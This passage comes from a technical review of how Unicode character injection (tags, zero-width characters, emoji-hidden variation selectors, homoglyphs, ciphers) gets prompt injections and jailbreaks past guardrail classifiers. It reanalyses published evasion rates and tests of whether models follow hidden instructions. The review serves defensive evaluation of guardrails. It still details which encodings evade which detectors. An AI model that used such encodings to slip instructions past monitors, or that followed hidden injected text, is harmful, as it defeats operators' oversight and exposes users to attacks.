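Fifteen letters were enough for about one text in eight, but further replacements beyond 20% made no difference. Applying NFKC first left the rate at 41%, as expected, because NFKC doesn't convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones.

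Creanga and Dinu suggest that homoglyphs turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones. Rare tokens are more likely than unknown ones here, because RoBERTa's tokenizer works at the byte level and kept all 130 characters in the test by Li and colleagues, so it should be able to represent a Cyrillic letter too. The detector probably received every letter of the altered text, but split into tokens that were rare in its training data.

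The percentages may not carry over to guardrails. This detector was badly calibrated, and at the same threshold it labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-made. It also seems to have relied on evidence from the whole text, because in a separate test on 50 samples, replacing individual words lowered the score enough to matter in only one. A prompt injection may depend on a few words, such as "ignore" and "instructions", so a handful of homoglyphs in the right places could have a larger effect on a guardrail, though this experiment can't confirm that.

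A larger model doesn't necessarily cope better with broken words. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of three sizes with Llama 3.2's tokenizer and measured how much accuracy each lost across all the alterations in their benchmark, which included spelling errors and missing accents as well as odd characters. Accuracy fell by 26% at 300 million and one billion parameters, and by 22% at seven billion. They conclude that the tokenizer matters more than size for this kind of robustness. However, these were language models answering quiz questions, not guardrails, and a guardrail's training might teach it to recognise particular broken words.

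### Training gaps

A classifier can receive all of the re-encoded text and still fail to detect it. Gao and colleagues counted the tokens that each of the 256 variation selectors produces in the tokenizers of six LLMs, and none of the tokenizers deleted any selector.

| Tokenizer | Most common number of tokens per selector | Share of selectors with that number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | 92.19% |
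| Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral | 4 | 93.75% |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 | 91.02% |

A tokenizer that spells characters in bytes should turn most variation selectors into four tokens each. UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, uses four bytes for each selector in the larger block, and that block's 240 selectors make up 93.75% of the total. The token sequences also remain distinct. In GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, two of the selectors start with the same two tokens and differ in the last two. A message hidden in selectors therefore survives tokenization, and a model could in principle learn to decode it, though this doesn't show how well underlying models do so.

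Llama Guard is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so it presumably has the same tokenizer and also receives the selectors. If it misses a message hidden in them, the more plausible cause is that its training data contained few or no attacks in this form, since the message wasn't deleted. It would then not have learned to associate a long run of byte tokens with an attack, even though the same words in ordinary letters would have raised the score.

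Hackett and colleagues argue that many of the evasions in their study occurred because a guardrail and an LLM can learn from entirely different data, so the LLM may understand an altered text that the guardrail has never learned to recognise. They also mention differences in how guardrails encode text and in how much they can take in. Their explanation is reasonable, but the experiments recorded verdicts and confidence scores, which don't show whether the tokenizer deleted the message or the classifier failed to recognise it.

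Hidden text also takes up space in the classifier's input window. At four tokens per character, 128 hidden characters would fill a 512-token window. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that length limits can make the two models read different text even when every character is ordinary, because most guardrails process about 512 tokens at a time, while an LLM may process hundreds of thousands.

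### Information loss

Some misses are unavoidable for a given tokenizer, however well the classifier is trained. Take the library visitor's question, "When does the reading room close on Sunday?", and the same question followed by a hostile instruction written in tag characters. If the guardrail's preprocessing deletes tag characters, the classifier receives the same tokens for both texts, so it gives them the same score.

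The two texts get the same score, so at any threshold the guardrail either passes both and misses an attack or blocks both and rejects a harmless text. Training doesn't help, because it changes f but not g. Making the verdict partly random doesn't help either. A guardrail that blocks this token sequence with probability b wrongly blocks h with probability b and wrongly passes m with probability 1 − b, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

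In practice, the classifier will nearly always miss the harmful message. If 9,999 of every 10,000 messages that reduce to these tokens are harmless, the classifier can block the remaining one only by blocking all the others, so any sensible training will teach it to let them all through.

The argument also requires the underlying model to receive different tokens for h and m and to act on the difference. If the software around the model also deletes the tags, the hidden instruction never reaches the model, and the classifier is right to pass m. This seems to happen in some products. Li and colleagues asked three free chatbots to repeat text containing their 130 invisible characters. When the text was typed into the chat, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat returned all 130, but ChatGPT returned only 32. ChatGPT returned 33 when the text was in an uploaded document. GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps all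 130, so something else probably removed the rest. The document lost 97 characters, which is also the number of tags Unicode has defined. This suggests a filter aimed at tags, though it could be a coincidence.

Deleting characters can also help a guardrail. When a tokenizer removes zero-width spaces from a hostile prompt, the altered prompt has the same tokens as the original. Both are hostile, so the same verdict is right for both. The same cleaning rule can thus undo a perturbation in one prompt and conceal a re-encoded instruction in another.

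An unknown token causes a milder form of the problem. T5-small's tokenizer produced exactly one token for each of 124 invisible characters, and Li and colleagues count these characters as recognised. But the number of tokens doesn't show whether the tokens differ. T5's vocabulary lacks even curly brackets, according to Altıntaş and colleagues, so it is unlikely to have separate entries for 124 invisible characters, and most of them probably became the same unknown token. A classifier with this tokenizer could detect hidden characters but not read them, so a hidden "thank you" would look the same as any hidden nine-character instruction. The operator could block every such text, but that would also block harmless uses such as the invisible marks that authors put in their documents.

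How often guardrails really lose information in this way is unclear. The evidence on deletion covers only some tokenizers:

- **Zero-width characters:** The tokenizers of mBERT and XGLM normalise or remove them. Most LLM tokenizers keep them.
- **Tags:** Unicode classes tags as format characters, and Li and colleagues drew their 130 from the control and format categories, so their set probably includes tags. RoBERTa's tokenizer and those of the GPT, Mistral and DeepSeek models kept every character in it. The tokenizers of mBERT and XGLM may delete tags along with zero-width characters, but *TokSuite* doesn't report on tags.
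- **Variation selectors:** The six LLM tokenizers that Gao and colleagues examined keep all of them. Selectors belong to a different Unicode category, so the test of 130 characters doesn't cover them.

None of these tests covers the tokenizers of DeBERTa-v3, mDeBERTa-v3 or ModernBERT. ProtectAI's detectors and the first Prompt Guard are built on the first two, and a detector from the company Vijil is built on ModernBERT. Hackett and colleagues tested all of these guardrails. Some may have missed tags and emoji-hidden messages because their tokenizers deleted the characters or merged them into an unknown token, but this is still a hypothesis.

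### Finding the cause of a miss

Anyone with access to an open guardrail can test the hypothesis by printing the tokens for a harmless sentence with and without a hidden message. If the two lists are identical, the message is lost before it reaches the classifier. If the hidden part appears only as unknown tokens, the classifier can detect its presence but not its content. If the tokens differ from one message to another and the score still doesn't change, the problem is a training gap. For perturbed text, the printout also shows whether a telling word has been split into several tokens. Customers of a closed service such as Prompt Shields can't run this test because they receive only the verdict.

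Training on altered examples can help with fragmentation and training gaps, but for information loss the operator has to change the preprocessing or have other software inspect the raw text first. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in systems built around LLMs, advises developers to compare the raw text with its normalised form and raise an alert if invisible characters have disappeared. It also advises them to test whether the safety tokenizer and the production tokenizer handle zero-width characters, direction controls and look-alike characters the same way.

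If both tokenizers delete the same characters, the underlying model doesn't receive the hidden message either, so the deletion no longer forces the guardrail into an error. Even with identical tokenizers, differences in training could let the underlying model understand tokens that the classifier never learned to associate with attacks. The operator may also be unable to check what a commercial provider removes before the text reaches its model, and the provider can change this at any time.

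## Whether the underlying model still understands the altered prompt

A difference between the guardrail and the underlying model helps an attacker only if the underlying model is the one that still gets the meaning. If an alteration confuses both models, the prompt gets through but no longer works. The claim that evasion is dangerous therefore depends on three premises:

- The guardrail labels the altered text benign.
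- The underlying model recovers the text's meaning.
- The model then does what the text asks.

In terms of probabilities, where a vertical bar means "given that":

P(success) = P(pass) × P(understand | pass) × P(act | pass and understand)

Suppose 80 of 100 altered prompts get past the guardrail, the model understands 40 of those, and it complies with 10 of the 40. The evasion rate is 80%, but only 10% of the prompts succeed end to end.

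An evasion rate measures only the probability that a prompt passes the guardrail. Hackett and colleagues placed their guardrails in front of GPT-4o-mini and checked whether altered prompts still worked, but they don't report success rates for those checks. They acknowledge as a limitation that the alterations may weaken the prompts, and they call for more rigorous measurement.

Replacing letters with digits can make different words identical. In the paper's examples, "a" and "h" both become 4, and "i" and "l" both become 1, so "hall" and "hail" would both become "4411". A model could tell them apart only from the rest of the sentence.

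Multiplying averages from separate experiments doesn't give the end-to-end rate, which is the share of altered prompts that both pass the guardrail and make sense to the model. A heavily altered prompt is probably more likely to pass and less likely to make sense, so the prompts that pass may be the ones the model understands worst. But an attacker who can try many versions needs only one that does both.

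Most tests of understanding use harmless tasks, such as altered maths problems, because a model that solves one must have understood most of the problem. When a model declines an altered harmful request, it may have understood the text and refused, or it may have failed to understand it.

### Familiar text in unfamiliar pieces

A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. For example, it might have a token for "library" but also have "lib", "rary" and each letter as separate tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on text split in these other ways, with the characters unchanged. It measured how much of its normal performance each model kept on 20 benchmarks, mostly quizzes and reasoning problems.

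| Model | Random cuts | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The three models are nearly the same size, so the gap between OLMo and Qwen must come from something else, such as training. The model that scored highest on normal text also lost the least.

Someone typing into a chatbot can't choose the tokens. They can split words in a similar way by putting a space or an invisible character between the letters, but this also adds tokens that the model has to ignore. The percentages therefore show only the performance lost to broken words, and real perturbed text will usually reduce performance more.

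Models seem to handle text split into characters by putting the words back together. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models text as single characters. At every layer, they compared the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes for each token) with its embeddings of whole words and word pieces. A token from the text's normal tokenization counted as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position. At the best layer, the models recovered between 51.1% and 96.8% of these tokens, depending on the model and the question set.

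The models also need these recovered words. Suppose a hidden state h at one of the letters in "library" contains a component along w, the direction that represents the whole word. The researchers removed that component:

h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩w

Here ⟨h, w⟩ measures how strongly h points in the direction of w. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers did this from the early layers onward, but hardly changed when they started in later layers, presumably because the model had already used the words. Accuracy and recovery also fell when they stopped letters of the same word from exchanging information in the early layers.

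Recovering more of the altered words doesn't always preserve more accuracy. On a set of easy science questions, Llama 3.2 3B recovered 69.9% of the tokens and lost 35.8 points of accuracy, while Qwen 2.5 7B recovered 53.8% and lost only 2.3 points. Llama recovers only about a quarter of the words in its early layers, and those it recovers later seem to come too late to help. Yang and colleagues found that early recovery is associated with robustness within a model family, but they couldn't trace the differences between families to any one design feature.

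Training affects what a model does with the words it recovers. Zheng and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, which uses examples to teach a model to answer requests. The untuned model correctly repeated oddly cut words 90.8% of the time, and the tuned one 92.0%. Both did little better than chance at telling oddly cut words from real misspellings. The researchers conclude that both versions understand such text and take it to be full of typos. The untuned model then continues in the same style, producing nonsense, while the tuned one answers in normal English.

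Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested how well OLMo 2 7B wrote programs at different stages of its training when prompts were split into different tokens than usual. Its success on these prompts rose gradually during general training, then jumped with instruction tuning. Success on normal prompts also jumped, and they don't know why the two rise together.

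These findings give one reason why an underlying model might understand a prompt that its guardrail misses. Assembling scattered letters into words takes several layers and a lot of training on text, and a small classifier may have fewer layers and less training. However, none of these experiments tested a guardrail.

### Misspellings and inserted characters

Real perturbations add noise on top of the fragmentation, and the loss of accuracy varies enormously between models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, DeepSeek's reasoning model solves 94.4% of problems on clean text and still solves 88.5% with one invisible control character after every character. Qwen3-30B drops from 95.6% to 57.5%, even when it writes out its reasoning first, and Llama 3.1 70B drops from 93.6% to 10.0%. With three invisible characters after each one, the scores are 70.6%, 2.2% and 1.1% respectively. The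 same invisible characters could therefore leave a prompt readable to one underlying model and meaningless to another.

Models do better when they first write out a clean copy of the problem. Including one worked example of this in the prompt raises Llama's score from 10.0% to 50.8%. An attacker could try to add such help, but plain instructions for cleaning up the text would also give the guardrail something to detect. The model's internal representation of noisy text also drifts further from that of the clean text as the input goes on, so a long jailbreak may be harder for the model to understand than a one-line injection.

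Ordinary typing errors also reduce accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B solved 84.5% of GSM8K problems on clean text. Mistyped keys reduced this to 70.6% and swapped letters to 56.9%, at the same low noise setting. Adding filler left accuracy at 84.0%, so the broken words caused the drop, not the extra length.

Maths is a hard test because misreading one number makes the answer wrong. A request such as "tell me when the reading room closes" can lose several letters and still be clear. These scores therefore probably understate how often a model would understand a simple instruction with the same noise.

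Averages also hide changes in the answers to individual prompts. Tran (2026) gives examples from *perturber*, an open-source IBM tool for altering prompts, in which a doubled space or a typo turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one. Swapping easily confused words barely changed any model's average accuracy, but about fifty of each model's answers changed, some for the better and some for the worse. Jain and colleagues found similar variation with recut prompts. The more cuts they tried, the more tasks the model solved at least once, including some it had failed with the normal cut. An attacker can also try several versions of a prompt, and the model may understand one even if it misreads another.

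There is less evidence on look-alike letters (homoglyphs) and decorative letters. In *TokSuite*, decorative letters hurt model performance much more than homoglyphs did, but the paper tested small models on simple questions, so its results don't show how often a model would understand a hostile prompt altered in these ways.

### Hidden messages in *Reverse CAPTCHA*

With re-encoded text, the model instead has to detect the hidden message, decode it and follow it. Graves tested this with 30 trivia questions, each paired with a hidden instruction to reply with a specific word rather than the correct answer. A response counted as compliance if it contained the hidden word but not the trivia answer.

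The hidden instructions used either zero-width characters, as binary digits, or Unicode tags. Graves also varied how much help the model received in its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes:

- No hint.
- A statement that certain code points are present and encode an instruction.
- The complete decoding rules.
- The complete rules, with a hidden message that also tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

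Each question has nine versions, eight that combine two encodings with four hint levels and a control with no hidden text, which makes 270 cases. Graves ran each case on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with and without a tool for running Python code, usually three times each, and collected 8,308 outputs. The table gives the compliance rates across both encodings and all four hint levels.

| Model | Without code execution | With code execution |
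|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

These averages combine very different conditions. With neither hints nor code, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With code but no hints, compliance ranged from 0 to 11%. With both, it reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding.

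Code execution matters because decoding is much easier for a program than for a language model. A program decodes a tag character by subtracting a fixed number from its code point, and decodes zero-width text by turning every eight digits into a letter. A model that can't run code has to do this while generating its answer, and errors add up. "Reply VIOLET" takes 96 zero-width characters, so a model that got each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole message right only 38% of the time. In Graves's test, when models that could run code complied, their answers typically contained a short decoding program.

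Even with the tool, the rates are low without hints, which suggests that detecting the message is a separate obstacle from decoding it. A trivia question gives a model no reason to write a decoder unless something points it to the invisible characters.

The models also differed in which encoding they followed more often. With code and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed 69 to 70% of the harmless zero-width instructions and almost none of those in tags. Claude Opus 4 followed all the tag instructions and 48 to 68% of the zero-width ones. Graves suggests that OpenAI's tokenizers may merge the tags while keeping zero-width characters distinct, and that Anthropic's may do the reverse, but he did not inspect the tokenizers.

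GPT-5.2 seems more likely to have failed because it never received the messages written in tags. The test by Li and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT filters out tags before they reach the model, and OpenAI's interface for developers may do the same. That would explain why GPT-5.2 failed even with the complete decoding rules and a tool to apply them. The cause remains unknown for Anthropic's models.

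Graves also compared harmless wording with the order to ignore earlier instructions. With the order, compliance fell from 32.0 to 23.9% for Opus 4 and from 11.8 to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 43.7 to 59.6% for Sonnet 4. The comparison isn't fair, because the order always came with complete decoding rules, while some of the harmless cases had no hint. The extra help could account for Sonnet's rise. The drops for the other two models are more convincing because they occurred despite that help. Those models may have decoded the message and recognised it as an attack.

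The hints are the main limit on what the experiment implies about real attacks, because someone who plants text in a web page or an e-mail normally can't write the system prompt. Graves notes that an attacker might supply decoding instructions through a tool description or a plugin, but treats the hinted results mainly as a measure of what the models can decode. The study is also the work of one researcher and covers only two providers. It leaves out variation selectors, so it doesn't cover messages hidden behind emoji. Its strict scoring could also miss some influence, because an answer that gave both words did not count as compliance.

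### A test on models of mid-2026

The homework tool from Aiersilan and colleagues provides newer evidence, with measurements up to 31 July 2026. Each assignment contained a tag-encoded instruction to begin the answer with a reminder about academic honesty and end it with a fixed code. The researchers gave each model four assignments, three times each, without hints, and checked whether the code appeared anywhere in the answer. They tested the closed models through the ordinary chat interface, as a student would.

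Seven of the thirteen configurations produced the code at least once, and the other six never did. Hosted chat models, including Claude and Gemini, complied most reliably. By contrast, Graves found rates of nearly zero without hints.

Newer models may be better at reading tags, but the homework study's test also favoured compliance. Its hidden instruction added something to the answer, so a model could follow it and still do the visible task, whereas in Graves's test the hidden answer had to replace the visible one. The chat products may also have had tools or system prompts that a bare developer interface lacks. The homework ratings are less precise, too, because each model had only twelve trials and the ratings combine the study's own measurements with vendors' announcements and other people's security reports.

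Even so, the study makes Graves's unhinted results less reassuring. It shows that some models will follow a harmless instruction in tags without anyone explaining the encoding, but not that they would follow a harmful one. The evidence for variation selectors is even weaker. Models can partly decode a message hidden in these characters when someone explains the scheme, but neither experiment tested whether they do so without an explanation.

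### Which premises hold for which text

A capable underlying model can usually understand lightly altered text. Heavier alteration can make the text unintelligible, particularly to weaker models and in long prompts. Whether a model that understands the request then complies depends on its safety training, and the alteration may also affect how well that training works. Zheng and colleagues cite work by Geh and colleagues in which deliberately chosen ways of splitting text into tokens led models to give unsafe answers. Someone who can only type text can't directly choose these splits, but the result suggests that a model can understand an oddly split request and be less likely to refuse it.

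Models do not reliably understand re-encoded text. Some can read certain encodings when given code execution and a hint, and some chat products can do so without a hint, but other models almost never can. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind the guardrails in the study by Hackett and colleagues, followed only 0.1% of the instructions written in tags in Graves's test, even though most came with hints and half the conditions included code execution. A guardrail that misses tags may therefore do little harm in front of GPT-4o-mini. The comparison is imperfect because the model also had a visible question to answer in Graves's test, which it would not have with a prompt written entirely in tags.

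The same guardrail failure can therefore become more or less risky when an operator replaces the underlying model or gives it a tool for running code. To measure the risk, the operator would have to send the same altered texts to both the guardrail and the current model, using harmless instructions to test whether the model understands them and prohibited ones to test whether it refuses.

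## How often character injection gets past guardrails

Hackett and colleagues posted evasion rates for named guardrails in April 2025. They presented the paper that August at the First Workshop on LLM Security in Vienna, under a new title, *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*. The figures below come from the April version.

### How the researchers ran the tests

The tests covered six guardrails: Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Meta's first Prompt Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo Guard jailbreak detector, a detector from Vijil and two versions of ProtectAI's detector. The prompt injections came from a public dataset of 10,296 hostile and harmless examples. Its test portion contains 650 hostile prompts, and removing the jailbreaks left 476 injections. A further 78 prompts, all jailbreaks, came from an open-source repository.

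The researchers used a program to alter every prompt with each of twelve character techniques, and recorded the guardrail's label before and after. An altered prompt counted as a success for the attacker if the guardrail labelled it benign, regardless of what GPT-4o-mini, the model behind the guardrail, did with it. The program seems to have applied each technique once, whereas Boucher and colleagues searched for the most damaging places to put the characters in *Bad Characters*, so an attacker willing to make many attempts might do better. The researchers also used each guardrail's highest-ranked label, so an operator who sets a stricter threshold might block some of the prompts that got through.

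Mindgard, the company behind the study, sells a platform that attacks customers' AI systems to find their weaknesses. Its summary of the study, *Outsmarting AI Guardrails with Invisible Characters and Adversarial Prompts*, advises companies to test their systems regularly with a variety of evasion techniques, so high evasion rates are good for its business. Mindgard has also published the original and altered prompts, so others can check the results.

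Mindgard disclosed the techniques to vendors between February 2024 and April 2025. All the vendors agreed to publication, and Microsoft and NVIDIA acknowledged the problems. Meta released Prompt Guard in July 2024, so the earliest disclosures can't have covered it.

### Rates by guardrail

The table gives the average evasion rate over the twelve techniques. Each column covers five guardrails, because NeMo Guard's detector appears only in the jailbreak results and ProtectAI v2 only in the injection results.

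| Guardrail | Prompt injections | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Vijil | 87.95% | 91.67% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 77.32% | 51.39% |
| Prompt Shields | 71.98% | 60.15% |
| Prompt Guard | 70.44% | 73.08% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 20.26% | – |
| NeMo Guard | – | 72.54% |

ProtectAI v2 detected altered injections far better than the other guardrails did. Only emoji smuggling and Unicode tags, the two techniques that re-encode the text, often got past it. Emoji smuggling always worked, which alone accounts for 8.3 points of the 20.26% average success rate across the twelve techniques. If Unicode tags also worked nearly every time, the other ten techniques averaged only about 4%. In that case, ProtectAI v2 would have resisted most of the character injection in the study if an operator had blocked or decoded those two kinds of hidden text before classification.

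Mindgard's conclusion that there is no best guardrail holds only when the comparison also includes attacks that change words, which got past ProtectAI v2 much more often than character injection did.

### Rates by technique

| Technique | Prompt injections | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji smuggling (text in variation selectors) | 100% | 100% |
| Unicode tags | 90.15% | 81.79% |
| Digits for letters | 81.18% | 94.62% |
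| "Bidirectional" (reversed) text | 78.69% | 99.23% |
| Upside-down text | 63.54% | 100% |
| Accents, homoglyphs, zero-width characters, underlines, full-width letters | 44–76% | 44–76% |
| Deleted letters | 26.82% | 7.95% |

Upside-down text uses characters that look like inverted Latin letters, so "library" becomes "ʎɹɐɹqıl". Like digits and reversed text, it looks strange to any reader, but it evaded the guardrails at least as often as most hard-to-see techniques.

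Jailbreaks appear easier to disguise than injections, but part of the gap arises because the two columns average different sets of guardrails. The injection averages include ProtectAI v2, which pulls them down. If it caught nearly all the injections written in upside-down text, the other four guardrails missed an average of about 79% of them, compared with 63.54% for all five.

Deleting letters got past guardrails least often, and it succeeded less often with jailbreaks than with injections. A jailbreak is usually longer than an injection, so it may still contain many recognisable words after random letters are deleted. Turning the whole text upside down, by contrast, leaves no ordinary words in a prompt of any length.

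The 100% success rate for emoji smuggling is unusual because it means no guardrail caught a single prompt. Mindgard attributes this to the guardrails' tokenizers, which it says remove the text hidden in the emoji before classification. The result fits that explanation well, since a classifier that received the hidden text as unfamiliar tokens would probably flag at least a few prompts by accident. But Microsoft doesn't publish the tokenizer for Prompt Shields, so the explanation is only an inference for that guardrail.

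The 100% also doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini could read the hidden text.

### Prompts the guardrails would have missed anyway

Hackett and colleagues also measured detection on unaltered prompts, and some guardrails missed many of the injections. Prompt Shields caught 58.92% of them and ProtectAI v1 caught 38.31%, so most injections got past ProtectAI v1 without any character changes.

The evasion rates include these ordinary misses. To estimate how much the alteration added, let m be the share of prompts that the guardrail misses unaltered and e the share that it misses after alteration. Even if every prompt in m is still missed after alteration, the remaining e − m must come from prompts that the guardrail used to catch. As a share of the prompts it used to catch, that is:

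(e − m) / (1 − m)

For Prompt Shields, m is 0.4108 and e is 0.7198, so (e − m)/(1 − m) is 0.3090/0.5892, or about 0.52. This means that when the average technique was applied, Prompt Shields missed about half of the injections it had previously caught.

| | Prompt Shields | ProtectAI v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed unaltered | 41.08% | 61.69% |
| Missed after alteration, on average | 71.98% | 77.32% |
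| Difference | 30.90 points | 15.63 points |
| Share of caught injections that then got through | 52% | 41% |

The values in the last row are minimums. Some alterations may make the guardrail catch prompts it originally missed. If that happened, more of the prompts it originally caught must have got through to produce the same total.

The baseline detection rates and the attack success rates also don't seem to count the same prompts. The detection rate of 58.92% is 383 out of 650, and no whole number out of 476 produces it. ProtectAI v1's 38.31% is 249 out of 650. But results for individual attacks on Prompt Shields fit a total of 476. For example, one word-changing attack's success rate of 63.03% is 300 out of 476. The baselines thus seem to include the 174 jailbreaks that the researchers removed before attacking.

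The size of the resulting error depends on how many of those 174 jailbreaks Prompt Shields caught:

- If it caught all of them, it caught only 209 of the 476 injections. It then missed 56% of them unaltered, and at least 36% of those it caught got through after alteration.
- If it caught none of them, it caught 383 of the 476. It then missed 20% unaltered, and at least 65% of those it caught got through.

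The true minimum for Prompt Shields is between 36% and 65%, so character injection clearly weakened it, though by less than the headline figure of 71.98% suggests. The same calculation for ProtectAI v1 gives a minimum between 0 and 57%, so its average can't establish that character injection made it any worse at detecting injections.

For other guardrails, prompts they would have missed unaltered account for very little of the evasion rate. Attacks that changed words got only 2.76% of injections past Prompt Guard on average. Unless rewording made missed prompts easier to catch, Prompt Guard must have caught about 97% of the injections unaltered, so nearly all of its 70.44% evasion rate is due to the altered characters. Several word-changing attacks got only 9 of the 78 jailbreaks past Prompt Shields. By the same reasoning, character injection worked on at least 55% of the jailbreaks that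 Prompt Shields had caught unaltered.

The correction also changes the comparison between ProtectAI's two versions. The second version caught about 80% of the altered injections, while the first caught about 40% of the unaltered ones. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from better detection in general, and less from specific resistance to odd characters.

### Typos, disguised keywords and ciphers

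In a second study, *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) evaluated fifteen models at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and included a test on harmless prompts. Thirteen are LLMs that their developers fine-tuned as guardrails, including the Llama Guard family, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. The other two are the same general-purpose Mistral model with different prompts. All fifteen check for unsafe content, whereas most of the detectors in the Mindgard study check for attempts to manipulate a model.

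The researchers used 100 clearly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, all in English. They altered the unsafe prompts in four ways. One was to rewrite each prompt by hand in indirect language, such as euphemisms. The other three changed the characters, and for typos and disguises a program first picked out each prompt's keywords:

- **Typos:** one error per keyword, such as a missing letter, a neighbouring key or two swapped letters. There were five variants.
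- **Disguised keywords:** six methods, such as removing the vowels ("lbrry"), spacing out the letters, or replacing them with look-alike digits and symbols.
- **Ciphers:** the whole message in Morse code, in the decimal code of each letter, or in ROT13, which moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet.

The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that each model missed. The figures for altered prompts are for an attacker who tries every variant in a group and succeeds if any of them works. The last row is the average across all fifteen models.

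| Model | Unaltered | Typos | Disguised keywords | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 50% | 65% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 48% | 64% | 100% |
| Average | 7% | 31% | 42% | 92% |

Most of these models missed few unaltered prompts, so their rates need less correction than those for Prompt Shields. The exception is ShieldGemma, which missed 28% of unaltered prompts. By the same formula, at least half of the prompts it had caught got past it once their keywords were disguised.

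Llama Guard 3 8B accounted for 56% of all guardrail downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face by February 2025, so its results affect the most users. One typo per keyword got a fifth of the unsafe prompts past it if the attacker could choose the best kind of typo. Each method was much less effective on its own. Putting spaces between letters, which had almost completely defeated the first Prompt Guard, raised Llama Guard's miss rate only from 1% to 3%, a difference of two prompts.

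The two studies tested a few of the same alterations, but the evasion rates differ greatly. Replacing letters with digits evaded Hackett and colleagues' guardrails 81 to 95% of the time. A similar change to keywords raised the average miss rate of Bassani and Sanchez's fifteen models from 7% to only 13%. The Llama Guard and Granite models are much larger than Prompt Guard, which may help them recognise altered words. Bassani and Sanchez also left the rest of each prompt intact, and blatantly unsafe requests are easy to recognise from context. The experiments don't show which of these differences explains the gap.

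### Reading altered text or blocking whatever looks odd

Typos and disguises seem to have almost no effect on Granite Guardian, but a model could get the same result by blocking every strange-looking prompt. To check for this, Bassani and Sanchez made the same changes to the safe prompts. The table compares two models of about eight billion parameters each.

| Alteration | Granite Guardian 3: unsafe missed | Granite Guardian 3: safe blocked | Llama Guard 3: unsafe missed | Llama Guard 3: safe blocked |
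|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Spaces between letters | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Vowels removed | 1% | 59% | 22% | 2% |
| Look-alike digits and symbols | 0% | 92% | 10% | 21% |
| ROT13 | 4% | 95% | 74% | 3% |
| Morse code | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Bassani and Sanchez suggest that Granite Guardian learned to treat camouflaged keywords as unsafe whatever the request. Their results for look-alike digits and symbols support this, since it blocked every unsafe prompt but also 92% of the safe ones. With spaced-out letters, however, it still told safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly, so its resistance to that disguise seems real.

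Morse code is the clearest case of guardrails classifying messages by form alone. The eight-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 3 let through every Morse message, safe or unsafe, while the two-billion-parameter version blocked them all. Testing the smaller model only on unsafe Morse messages would therefore have shown perfect detection.

Bassani and Sanchez conclude that guardrails can't interpret ciphered requests. Llama Guard 3 may be a partial exception for ROT13. It blocked 26 of the 100 unsafe messages but only 3 of the safe ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

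How much these false positives matter depends on the users. Few people write harmless questions in Morse code, but many make typing errors. Granite Guardian 3 8B blocked 27% of the safe prompts with one mistyped letter per keyword. An operator of a public chatbot would probably find that rate unacceptable.

Hackett and colleagues tested the guardrails only on hostile prompts. ProtectAI v2's low evasion rate could therefore mean that it detected the attacks despite the altered characters, that it treats unusual characters as a sign of an attack, or some of both. Testing it on harmless messages with altered characters would show which.

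With 100 prompts in each group, small differences between the models Bassani and Sanchez tested mean little. A measured miss rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 13 to 29% on similar prompts. They warn that a good result on such blatant requests doesn't guarantee one on subtler requests. They didn't test invisible characters or Unicode tags, so their results can't confirm the Mindgard figures for those techniques.

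### Whether the figures still hold

A brief search in October 2026 found no published retest of the six guardrails' current versions. The 2025 evasion rates may be out of date, since Meta has replaced Prompt Guard and Microsoft can change Prompt Shields without customers noticing. The difference between ProtectAI's two versions shows how much a single update can change the rate.

Newer guardrails come with tests by their own developers. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), for example, presents a guardrail trained to resist disguises such as transliteration, replaced characters and inserted symbols. Its developers tested it on eight kinds of alteration, but five of these were also among the eight used in training. The three new ones were changing the text to lower case, changing it to capitals and rewriting it informally, which are mild compared with most of the twelve techniques in the Mindgard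 study. Good results on such a test would mainly show that the guardrail recognises alterations it was trained on.

Operators can retest guardrails themselves with the prompts Mindgard published, because each entry pairs the original text with its altered version and names the technique. Sending both versions to the guardrail would give the baseline and the evasion rate for the same prompts, which avoids the mismatch between 650 and 476. The dataset contains only attacks, so operators would have to add harmless messages with the same alterations to measure false positives.

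## Changing words by gradient or by importance score

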